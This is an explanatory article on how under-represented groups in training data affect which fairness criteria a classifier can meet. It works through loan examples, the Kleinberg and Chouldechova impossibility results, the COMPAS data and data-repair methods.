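# How under-representation in training data limits which fairness criteria a model can meet, even after repair

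## Under-representation, fairness criteria and data repair

A classifier is a model that sorts people into two classes, such as applicants who will repay a loan and applicants who will not. It learns from past records, called the training sample. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts then apply it to new people, called the target population. Under-representation means that the training sample holds too few records of some group, or an unrepresentative selection of them.

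Researchers have proposed several statistical criteria for whether a classifier treats groups alike, and ways to repair a faulty sample before training a model on it. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, write that under-representation can "inherently limit the fairness metrics which are attainable, even after repair". How far this is true depends mostly on which records are missing and why.

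A group's share is the fraction of people or records that belong to it. Its base rate is the fraction of its members whose true outcome is positive. A sample can distort one without distorting the other.

### One population and three faulty samples

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 (20%) from group B. Exactly half of each group would repay, so with repayment as the positive outcome, both base rates are 1/2. Now suppose there are three training samples, each containing everyone in A but only some of B.

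In the random-loss sample, one in four members of B remains, regardless of anything about them. In the missing-positives sample, all of B's negatives remain but a random half of B's positives have disappeared. The approved-only sample contains just the people to whom an earlier lender gave a loan. Say that this lender approved everyone in A, but in B only the 1,000 applicants with a long credit history, of whom 700 would repay. (Of the 1,000 with a short history, 300 would.)

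| Records | B's positives | B's negatives | B's share | B's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 1/2 |
| Random-loss sample | 250 | 250 | 5.9% | 1/2 |
| Missing-positives sample | 500 | 1,000 | 15.8% | 1/3 |
| Approved-only sample | 700 | 300 | 11.1% | 7/10 |

The random-loss sample is the only one of the three with the right base rate, although it looks the worst when judged only by B's share.

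The retention rate, written β, makes the difference exact. It is the probability that a record of a given kind stays in the sample. If a group has base rate p, and its positives and negatives stay with probabilities β₊ and β₋, its base rate in the sample is

pβ₊ / (pβ₊ + (1 − p)β₋).

In proportional under-representation, the two retention rates are equal, so they cancel in the formula and the base rate stays the same, however small the rates are. In label-dependent under-representation, the rates differ and the base rate changes. For example, with p = 1/2, β₊ = 1/2 and β₋ = 1, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models label-dependent under-representation by keeping each positive record of the disadvantaged group with probability β.

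The approved-only sample is a case of feature-dependent selection, since the earlier lender never saw the outcomes. It looks like label-dependent loss when counted by outcome, because 70% of B's positives remain and only 30% of its negatives. The sample has no one in B with a short credit history. Among people with a long history, 70% repay in both the sample and the population, so the relationship between that feature and the outcome is unchanged.

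All three patterns occur in practice. Adience, a collection of face photographs for testing software that guesses a person's gender, is close to the proportional pattern. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled 2,194 of its subjects by skin type and found that 302, or 13.8%, had darker skin. The mix of outcomes was similar in both groups, with women making up about 54% of the darker-skinned subjects and 52% of the lighter-skinned ones. These counts do not show whether the darker-skinned faces are a fair sample in other respects, such as lighting or pose.

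A widely used dataset on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, has a label-dependent loss of records that went unnoticed for years. Journalists at ProPublica built the dataset in 2016 to check COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and they meant to follow each person for two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that their rule kept anyone who had been observed for two years or had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who entered too late for a full two-year follow-up, the rule therefore kept the reoffenders and dropped everyone else. As a result, the dataset contained 998 too many reoffenders, and the apparent reoffending rate rose from 36.2% to 45.1%. The missing records here were negatives from both racial groups, and the apparent rate rose from 43% to 51% among Black defendants and from 30% to 39% among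 white defendants.

Feature-dependent selection is perhaps the most common pattern in fields where fairness matters. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, list several examples. A bank learns about default only from applicants it approved. A court sees who fails to appear only among defendants it did not detain. Child welfare agencies train risk tools on the cases that caseworkers chose to investigate. Each institution then applies the resulting model to everyone, including the kinds of people whom earlier decisions kept out of the data.

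### The fairness criteria

Suppose that a new classifier makes the following predictions for the whole target population.

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Group B | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

A true positive is someone who would repay and whom the classifier approves; a false negative would repay but meets with a refusal. False positives get approval and would default, and true negatives are the would-be defaulters whom the classifier turns down. Three rates follow from these counts. For group B:

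- The true positive rate is the fraction of actual positives whom the classifier approves: 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.8.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of actual negatives whom it approves: 200 / (200 + 800) = 0.2.
- The positive predictive value is the fraction of approvals that turn out to be right: 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.8.

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are equal here only because the classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives. The first is calculated over people who would repay, and the second over people who were approved.

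Demographic parity requires only that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate, regardless of true outcomes. The classifier in the table meets it by approving half of A and half of B. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds as the prediction being independent of group among people with the same true outcome. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, so that an approval is equally reliable for each group. The classifier meets all of these criteria, even though it is imperfect, because the two groups have equal base rates. When base rates differ, the criteria begin to conflict.

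Many models give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Calibration within groups then requires that, in each group, a fraction s of the members with score s have a positive outcome. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser version that she calls test fairness, in which a given score must correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. That likelihood need not equal the score, which suits COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

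Test fairness does not in general imply predictive parity once a cut-off turns scores into decisions, although Chouldechova treats it as if it does. Suppose scores are calibrated in groups A and B, and the cut-off is 0.5. If half of the approved people in A score 0.9 and half score 0.6, 75% of them will repay. If everyone approved in B scores 0.6, only 60% will repay, so predictive parity fails.

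The definition of a positive also determines which error harms the person being scored. In lending, a positive prediction brings a loan, so the person harmed is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused, a false negative. In the COMPAS data, a positive is a new offence, so the harm falls on a defendant who is scored as high risk but never reoffends, a false positive.

### Fair on which population?

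Each of these rates is a fraction of some set of people, and changing the set can change the rate. We can show this by keeping the classifier fixed and measuring its performance for group B on each of the three samples. For the approved-only sample, we also assume that 650 of the 800 true positives and 150 of the 200 false positives in B have a long credit history. The results below ignore chance variation.

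| Group B, measured on | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Random-loss sample | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Missing-positives sample | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Approved-only sample | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 80% |

Group A's figures stay at 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 and 50%. On the missing-positives sample, the classifier still satisfies equalized odds, because losing positives at random removes true positives and false negatives in equal proportion. But it seems to violate demographic parity and predictive parity, though it satisfies both in the target population. A lender who trusted the sample might make approval harder for group B until B's positive predictive value in the sample reached 0.80. B's value in the target population would then be about 0.89, so the correction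 would create a disparity where none existed.

Barenstein's corrected COMPAS data show the same pattern. Removing the surplus reoffenders leaves the false positive rate unchanged at 0.323 but lowers the positive predictive value from 0.61 to 0.52. The false negative rate hardly changes, but only because the surplus reoffenders had received high scores about as often as the other reoffenders (62% against 63%).

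On the approved-only sample every figure is wrong, and equal opportunity seems to fail in B's favour. Kallus and Zhou therefore define equal opportunity and equalized odds with respect to either the recorded people or the target population, and they count a policy as actually fair only if it meets the criterion for the target population. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns of a related problem for lenders and other decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept. They can accept equally qualified people from each group and still miss a disparity among those they rejected.

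### Missing records and wrong labels

Under-representation, where the data include too few people from a group, is a separate fault from wrong labels, where people are included but their recorded outcomes are false. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable. Collecting more records of women doesn't improve his model, because the labels are scores from human assessors who underrate women, and the new records contain the same error.

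In the loan example, suppose that half of B's positives stay in the data but are labeled "negative". B then has 500 recorded positives and 1,500 recorded negatives. Its share of the data is still 20%, but its base rate has dropped to 1/4. The classifier's false positive rate for B now appears to be 0.4 instead of 0.2, because 400 of the people it rightly approves are counted as false positives. If those mislabeled records had been dropped instead, the base rate would be 1/3 and the false positive rate would still be 0.2.

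Both faults can occur in the same dataset. Police records omit many people who live where officers seldom patrol, which is a selection problem. Arrest also stands in for crime in these records, so an offender who was never arrested may count as a non-offender.

Papers define under-representation differently. Blum and Stangl reserve "under-representation bias" for loss of records that depends on their labels. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) uses "sample bias" for uneven sampling across groups and outcomes, and contrasts it with "label bias". In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues use under-representation to mean the random removal of a group's records. They removed such records from the training portions of seven datasets, flipped positive labels to negative in other runs, and tested the resulting models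 on unaltered data. Random removal led to less discrimination than they had expected from the literature, and label bias was more critical. These results are evidence only about proportional under-representation, because the experiment did not remove positives alone.

### Measuring representation

*Representation Bias in Data*, a survey by Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), describes two main measures of representation. The representation rate is the ratio of the smaller group's records to the larger group's, which must reach some threshold. Coverage requires a minimum number of records in each group, whatever the size of the others. The survey mentions about 30 records, or 20 to 50, as rules of thumb for this minimum.

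The representation rate and the minimum count can disagree sharply. The random-loss sample has a representation rate of only 500/8,000, about 0.06, yet its 500 records of B easily meet any of those minimum counts. A low ratio is not always a sampling fault. The loan applicants themselves have a ratio of only 0.25, so a sample that met a threshold of 0.8 could not also match their proportions. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfectly representative sample may hold too few records of a group that makes up 5% of the population for a model to learn about it reliably.

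Langbridge and colleagues object that both measures need a threshold fixed in advance, even though the number of records needed depends on how complex the group's data are. They propose collecting records of each subgroup until new ones barely change the estimate of its distribution.

Neither measure detects a distorted base rate unless the analyst counts positives and negatives separately. Shahbazi and colleagues obscure this by using "base rate" for the relative number of records in each group. They conclude that unequal group sizes make it impossible to satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity together, but the loan classifier satisfies both with groups of 8,000 and 2,000.

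Often nobody can compute either measure because the records omit group membership. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024) examined 54 public image collections and found that only three recorded skin type. One of these, Fitzpatrick 17k, had 16,577 images, of which 635 showed the darkest of six skin types.

### Repair and its alternatives

Repair means changing the training data before training the model. An analyst can give some records more weight, duplicate or delete records, transform people's features so they reveal less about group membership, or add real or synthetic records. Developers can then train any kind of model on the repaired data, which Langbridge and colleagues give as one reason these methods are popular.

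Other interventions leave the data unchanged. One constrains the learner to find the most accurate classifier among those that satisfy a criterion such as equal opportunity. Another adjusts a finished model's outputs, typically by setting a different cut-off score for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro's method works this way and needs no access to the training data.

Constraints and adjustments still need records to check the chosen criterion against, and usually the only ones available come from the faulty sample. In Blum and Stangl's analysis, the learner must satisfy its fairness constraint on the biased data, although the aim is a classifier that performs well on the true population. Repair tries to bring the data closer to that population first, so the analyst must know something about what is missing.

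## Why differing base rates make fairness criteria conflict

Despite its errors, the loan classifier satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, because half of each group would repay. Suppose instead that only a third of group B would repay, while A's base rate stays at 1/2. If the classifier keeps a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, it approves 40% of B and 50% of A. Its positive predictive value is 0.67 in B and 0.80 in A. A lender could close either gap by changing the cut-off for B, but then the error rates would differ between the groups. Two results from 2016 show that a better design cannot avoid this problem unless the model makes no errors.

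### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate the probability of a positive outcome. They considered calibration within groups together with two other conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

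The two balance conditions extend equalized odds to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the score predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs little more than addition. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have a positive outcome. Calibration implies that the group's scores add up to pN. (If 20 people each score 0.3, their scores add up to 6, and 6 of them are positives.) Let y be the average score of the positives and x the average score of the negatives. Then

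pNy + (1 − p)Nx = pN.

Dividing by N and rearranging gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the same values satisfy both groups' equations only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every positive then scores 1 and every negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

For example, suppose that people who would repay score 0.7 on average in both groups. Those who would default must then average 0.3 in A, where p = 1/2, and 0.15 in B, where p = 1/3. Future defaulters in A therefore score twice as high on average as those in B.

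The conflict arises however the risk is estimated, whether by a doctor or an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of who is a carrier must either be miscalibrated for at least one sex or give different average risks to male and female carriers, or to male and female non-carriers.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not guarantee that a good model will meet them. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets all three in this case, but that score is useless for choosing among applicants. The most accurate score may still violate balance, for instance because the available features reveal more about A's applicants than about B's.

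Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose each condition holds only to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positives in each group score at least 1 − f(ε) on average, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This function goes to zero as ε does, but slowly. It is about 0.105 at ε = 0.01 and 0.32 at ε = 0.05, so the theorem does not rule out a base-rate gap of 30 percentage points at a tolerance of 5%.

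### Error rates and predictive value

Chouldechova found a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, FNR for the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of N people with base rate p, the classifier correctly approves Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so the number of false positives is

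Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is this number divided by the N(1 − p) actual negatives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because each group's rate is proportional to its odds of a positive outcome, p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. The only exceptions are a classifier whose approvals are always right and one that approves no actual positives.

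This identity largely explains a public dispute over the COMPAS risk score. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which gives odds of reoffending of 1.04 and 0.64. Even if predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which widened the difference.

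Chouldechova lists three ways to resolve the conflict: accept unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal predictive values. The first would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, if false positive rates were equal and the predictive value for Black defendants were held at the white defendants' 0.591. She therefore suggests that unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best choice.

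Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups, the approval rates differ by the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). In the example at the start of this section, the difference is 1/6 × 0.6, or 10 percentage points. It disappears only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than chance.

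*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) brings these conflicts together by considering three properties: the score is independent of group membership, it is independent of group membership among people with the same outcome, and it has the same meaning in every group. When base rates differ, an imperfect score that carries any information can have at most one of these properties.

The last property is stronger than predictive parity, which concerns only the people whom a classifier approves. Suppose a lender approves 30% of each group, and 80% of those approved in each group repay. This satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity even if the base rates are 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B. It does not satisfy the last property, because 37% of the refused applicants in A would have repaid but only 13% in B.

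The conflict also depends on whether a criterion applies to the scores or to the decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that calibrated scores can sometimes yield decisions with equal error rates. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity, because decisions based on calibrated scores can still have unequal predictive values.

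### Group share is not base rate

The group's size, N, cancels out in both derivations, so the same criteria conflict whatever the groups' relative sizes. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate although they were the better-represented group, with 60% of the records.

Langbridge and colleagues nevertheless cite Kleinberg and colleagues to support their claim that representation bias can limit which fairness metrics a model can meet, even after repair. They define representation bias only by whether a subgroup has enough records for a model to learn its distribution, which the theorem does not address. Their example is a census dataset in which non-white people have less education on average and hence lower predicted salaries. If that difference also exists in the population, collecting more records of non-white people will not remove it.

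Shahbazi and colleagues use "base rate" in an unusual way, to mean each group's share of the dataset instead of the rate of an outcome within each group. If a dataset had 5,000 people from each group, and half of one group and a third of the other repaid, the fairness criteria would conflict because the repayment rates differ. Under Shahbazi and colleagues' definition, however, the theorem would not apply to this dataset, because the groups are the same size.

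Under-representation can still limit which fairness criteria a model can meet if the missing records change a group's base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the data came from, so their theorem applies to a faulty sample as well as to the target population. Criteria that are compatible in the population can therefore conflict in the sample, or the reverse. If positive and negative cases are missing in equal proportion, the base rate stays the same apart from chance variation. The model can be less accurate for the smaller group in that case, but not because the criteria conflict.

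A group's share of the data can also affect the measured size of a conflict. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) measures violations by mutual information, which is zero when two variables are unrelated. When equalized odds holds, the violations of demographic parity and predictive parity add up to the mutual information between group and outcome. This total is an average over everyone, so it becomes small when one group is rare, even if the base rates are far apart.

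### How missing positives create a conflict

If the sample keeps a fraction β of B's positives and all of B's negatives, the odds p/(1 − p) in the sample are β times those in the population. The odds that an approval is correct, PPV/(1 − PPV), equal p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR, so they are also multiplied by β.

This explains the low predictive value for B in the missing-positives sample. With β = 1/2, B's odds fall from 1 to 1/2, and the number of correct approvals for every mistaken one falls from four to two.

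Now suppose a developer takes the sample at face value and requires a predictive value of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups. Chouldechova's identity then determines the false positive rates:

- For A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.
- For B: 1/2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1.

The resulting model performs as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
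| Predictive value in the sample | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predictive value in the population | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Approval rate in the population | 50% | 45% |

In the population, the new model violates equalized odds and demographic parity as well as predictive parity.

The developer may not be able to build this model. It must approve B's applicants who would repay at eight times the rate of those who would not, whereas the original ratio was four. If the features do not separate B's applicants that well, the developer can reach the ratio only with a stricter cut-off, which pushes the true positive rate below 0.8 and denies loans to more people in B who would have repaid.

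### Which conflicts repair can remove

Whether repair helps depends on whether the base rates differ in the population, the data or both. In the following table, A's base rate is 1/2 throughout.

| | B's base rate in the population | B's base rate in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict created by sampling | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real conflict hidden by repair | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Conflict in both | 1/3 | 1/5 |

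**Conflict created by sampling.** Repair can remove this one. Giving each remaining positive in B a weight of 2 restores the base rate of 1/2, and the criteria become compatible again. The analyst must know β to choose the weight, however, and the sample does not reveal it. A sample with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives could have lost half its positives, or it could be an accurate picture of a group with a base rate of 1/3. (Under some conditions, a fairness constraint during training can recover the right classifier even when β is unknown.)

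Repairing data can hide a real conflict between fairness criteria. Suppose B's base rate really is 1/3, but an analyst wrongly attributes this to missing records and doubles the weight of B's positives. On the repaired data, the classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 has a positive predictive value of 0.8 for both groups. Among real applicants, a third of the loans to B fail, compared with a fifth of those to A. The classifier still satisfies equalized odds because the extra weight does not affect its error rates, but it satisfies predictive parity and demographic parity only on the repaired data.

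Equalizing base rates can also hide other disparities. Sariola and colleagues used data from an audit study of age discrimination in hiring, designed to isolate the effect of age from other differences between applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that resampling the data to equal base rates seemed to produce parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against the audit data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds that in some conditions the measured discrimination changed direction. The cause was biased labels in the test data rather than missing records, but in repaired data too, equal base rates are not evidence that a model treats the groups equally.

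Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, deliberately equalize base rates. They transform data to approximate a fictitious world in which attributes such as race and gender have no causal effect on the outcome. Base rates are then equal, and they show that the usual fairness criteria hold simultaneously. They tested the approach in simulations and on US mortgage data. They consider the assumption of equal base rates justified if the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

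If biased data collection produced the gap in default rates, the equal rates in the fictitious world match those in the target population, and equalizing them corrects a sampling fault. If past discrimination left people in B with lower incomes, B's applicants may really default more often. A lender or a legislature may still decide that this history should not count against B, but if those rates do differ, the criteria will conflict when anyone measures them on actual repayments.

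In the table's last row, the sample is missing half of B's positives, and B also has a lower base rate than A in the population. The classifier's predictive value for B is 0.50 in the sample. Correct weighting raises it to the true figure of 0.67, which is still below A's 0.80. The fairness criteria therefore conflict in the population as well as in the sample, and a choice between them remains after repair.

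This conflict applies to COMPAS, at least if rearrest is the outcome of interest. Barenstein's correction for the surplus reoffenders lowered both groups' rates, but the ratio of their odds rose slightly, from about 1.6 to 1.8, so removing the sampling error did not ease the conflict. It is unclear whether the groups differ as much in actual offending. Chouldechova notes that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI statistics she cites, so some people recorded as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. If the chance of being caught differs by group, the recorded base rates are misleading, and correcting the follow-up rule cannot fix that.

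Base rates in the population can change too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who adjust their behaviour to the decision rule. In this model, a designer who can also set the stakes of the decision can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect but useful classifier can meet both criteria only if the groups end up with equal base rates. Here that equality comes from people changing how they act, and repairing past records cannot bring about that change.

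### How much a small tolerance helps

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues object that few practitioners need exact equality. They argue that many supposedly impossible combinations of fairness criteria become possible if a gap of a few percentage points is acceptable.

A small change to the loan example supports them. If the base rates are 50% in A and 40% in B, and both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the predictive value is 0.80 for A and 0.73 for B. A slightly stricter cut-off for B might lower its true positive rate to 0.76 and its false positive rate to 0.16. B's predictive value would then rise to 0.76, and all three rates would be within four points of A's. If B's base rate were 1/3, the same adjustment would leave a ten-point gap in predictive value.

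Bell and colleagues used a computer to count such solutions. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and listed the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups, over a wide range of base rates. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 points increased the number of solutions from 3,640 to 199,314. They conclude that a tolerance of 5 points is workable with base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases 20, though they are unsure how far these figures generalize.

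They also derived a formula for error rates and accuracy. With tolerance γ and base-rate gap d, the fraction of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²,

provided that d is at least 2γ. For γ = 0.05 and d = 0.2, this is 75%. But accuracy is a much easier criterion to equalize than predictive value. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 is right about 80% of people in any group, whatever its base rate. The formula therefore says little about the conflict with predictive parity.

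Their experiments used five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For each of 32 combinations of task and sensitive attribute, they looked for a list of people to select that would nearly equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, with 30% of the selections wrong. Only three combinations had no solution at any list length. The number of solutions depended on the base rates themselves as well as the gap between them, and solutions were most plentiful when base rates were close to 50%. For a travel-time task with base rates from 49% to 69% across racial groups, they found suitable lists containing 5% to 55% of the records. For a Ukrainian school examination with rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, they found none.

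This evidence is limited because the search program chose people using their true outcomes. It could pick exactly the false positives that would balance the groups, while a real model has to predict outcomes from features. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that suitable selections exist, and they leave open how to find a model that makes them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) nevertheless cites their work as showing that impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs.

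Smola and Smola give a limit that holds for every model. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in approval rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / (base-rate gap).

The left side measures how well the classifier separates positives from negatives. When the tolerances ε and ρ are both five points, a base-rate gap of 10 points doesn't limit this separation, a gap of 20 points limits it to 0.5, and a gap of 40 points limits it to 0.25. So Bell and colleagues are right about moderate gaps, but the tolerance must grow with the gap for the model to remain useful.

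Approximately meeting two fairness criteria can also make a third worse. If the base rates are 1/2 for A and 1/3 for B, a more lenient cut-off for B might raise its true positive rate to 0.85 and its false positive rate to 0.25. B's approval rate then rises from 40% to 45%, and demographic parity and equalized odds both hold to within five percentage points. But B's predictive value falls from 0.67 to 0.63, further below A's 0.80.

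A developer's check of whether a model meets a tolerance is also only as reliable as the data used for it. Losing half of B's positives from the data moved B's measured predictive value by 13 points, more than twice a five-point tolerance, even though the groups did not differ in the population.

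## What goes wrong when a group has too few examples

The random-loss sample in the loan example keeps 500 of group B's 2,000 applicants and leaves B's base rate at 1/2, so it creates no new conflict between fairness criteria. A model trained on it may still serve B badly, for two reasons. First, with few records of B, training can estimate B's pattern only imprecisely, though this error shrinks as B's sample grows. Second, if a single decision rule covers both groups, training fits it mainly to A, which supplies most of the records. Collecting more records in the same proportions does not correct this bias toward A.

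### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts. It defines them by considering the same kind of model trained many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size.

- Noise is the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible with the available features. Two applicants with identical records may still differ in whether they repay.
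- Bias is the error that arises where the majority vote of all these models departs from the Bayes-optimal classifier. The word is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises where single models depart from the majority vote because of accidents in their samples.

When suitably weighted, noise, bias and variance add up to the group's error rate. Variance counts as negative wherever the models' majority vote is wrong, because a model that disagrees with a wrong vote is right. For example, if the best decision for an applicant is approval but 80% of the models refuse, bias contributes 1 and variance contributes −0.2. The total is 0.8, which is the fraction of models that differ from the best decision.

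The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Chen and colleagues prove this for overall error and for false positive and false negative rates, so this decomposition also applies to equalized odds.

Collecting more records of a group reduces variance. It also reduces bias if the model is flexible enough to approach the Bayes-optimal classifier as the data grow, but a model restricted to, say, a straight line stays biased. Noise falls only if someone measures new features. If noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected error rates in both only by adding bias or variance to one of them.

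Chen and colleagues describe how a group's error falls with n, the number of its own records, by the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where δ is the noise plus any bias that remains with unlimited data. Suppose that α = 1, β = 1/2 and δ = 0.10 for both groups of loan applicants. With 8,000 records, A's error is 11.1%. B's is 12.2% with all 2,000 records and 14.5% with the 500 in the random-loss sample, so the gap grows from 1.1 to 3.4 points. Halving the part of B's error above 10% takes four times as many records.

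An analyst can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to tell apart because the Bayes-optimal classifier is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. The curve also treats each group's error as depending only on that group's own records. In a shared model, A's records help B if features predict outcomes the same way for both groups, and can harm B if they don't.

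### One rule for two groups

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score x and approves everyone above some threshold. In group A, x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people repay if x is above 0. In group B, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and people repay if x is above −1. Half of each group would repay. People in B score one unit lower than equally reliable people in A, perhaps because x depends on a kind of credit that people in B seldom use.

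A threshold t between −1 and 0 makes two kinds of error. It approves A's defaulters between t and 0, who are |t|/4 of A, and refuses B's repayers between −1 and t, who are (1 − |t|)/4 of B. If w is A's share of the records, the overall error rate is

w|t|/4 + (1 − w)(1 − |t|)/4.

This is linear in |t|, so the best shared threshold is at one end. It is 0 when A is the majority and −1 when B is.

| | TPR for A | FPR for A | TPR for B | FPR for B |
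|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared threshold −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 for A and −1 for B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0, the lender refuses half of the people in B who would repay, so equal opportunity fails. Demographic parity also fails, because the lender approves 50% of A and 25% of B. Every approval is correct, so predictive parity holds and an audit of approved loans alone would find nothing wrong.

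B's share matters here only when it crosses one half. Raising it from 6% to 20% or even 49% leaves the threshold at 0 and B's true positive rate at 0.5. Above one half, the threshold moves to −1 and the errors fall on A instead. Equal shares do not solve the problem either, because every threshold from −1 to 0 is then equally accurate and none satisfies equalized odds.

Separate thresholds remove the errors, so every criterion holds. They also need little data. If a developer puts B's threshold halfway between the highest defaulter and the lowest repayer among m records of B, the expected error is about 1/(2m), or 0.1% for 500 records. The shared threshold misclassifies 25% of B however many records the developer collects. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that entire 25% is bias, because the lender's rule does not use group membership. If membership is unavailable as a feature, the same errors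 count as noise, because no rule could then distinguish A's defaulters between −1 and 0 from B's repayers.

### The "No-Free-Fairness" bound

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that finite samples make disparity unavoidable even when a perfect classifier exists. The relevant theorem concerns yes-or-no classification without noise. Take a group that makes up a fraction p of the population. Let e₁ be a trained model's error rate inside the group and e₂ its error rate outside. Than measures disparity by the ratio

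R = e₂ / max(e₁, c),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that keeps the ratio from exploding when e₁ is tiny. The theorem states that for every learning method and every sample size n, there is a noise-free task on which the expected value of R is at least 1/4. The expected overall error is then at least c(1 − p) times the expected R.

The proof constructs such a task by making everyone inside the group a negative, dividing the people outside it into at least 2n cells of equal size, and assigning each cell's label by coin flip. A sample of n records can reach at most n cells, so at least half the cells have no record. The learner can only guess the labels of those cells and is wrong half the time. The error rate outside the group is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and R is at least as large because its denominator is at most 1.

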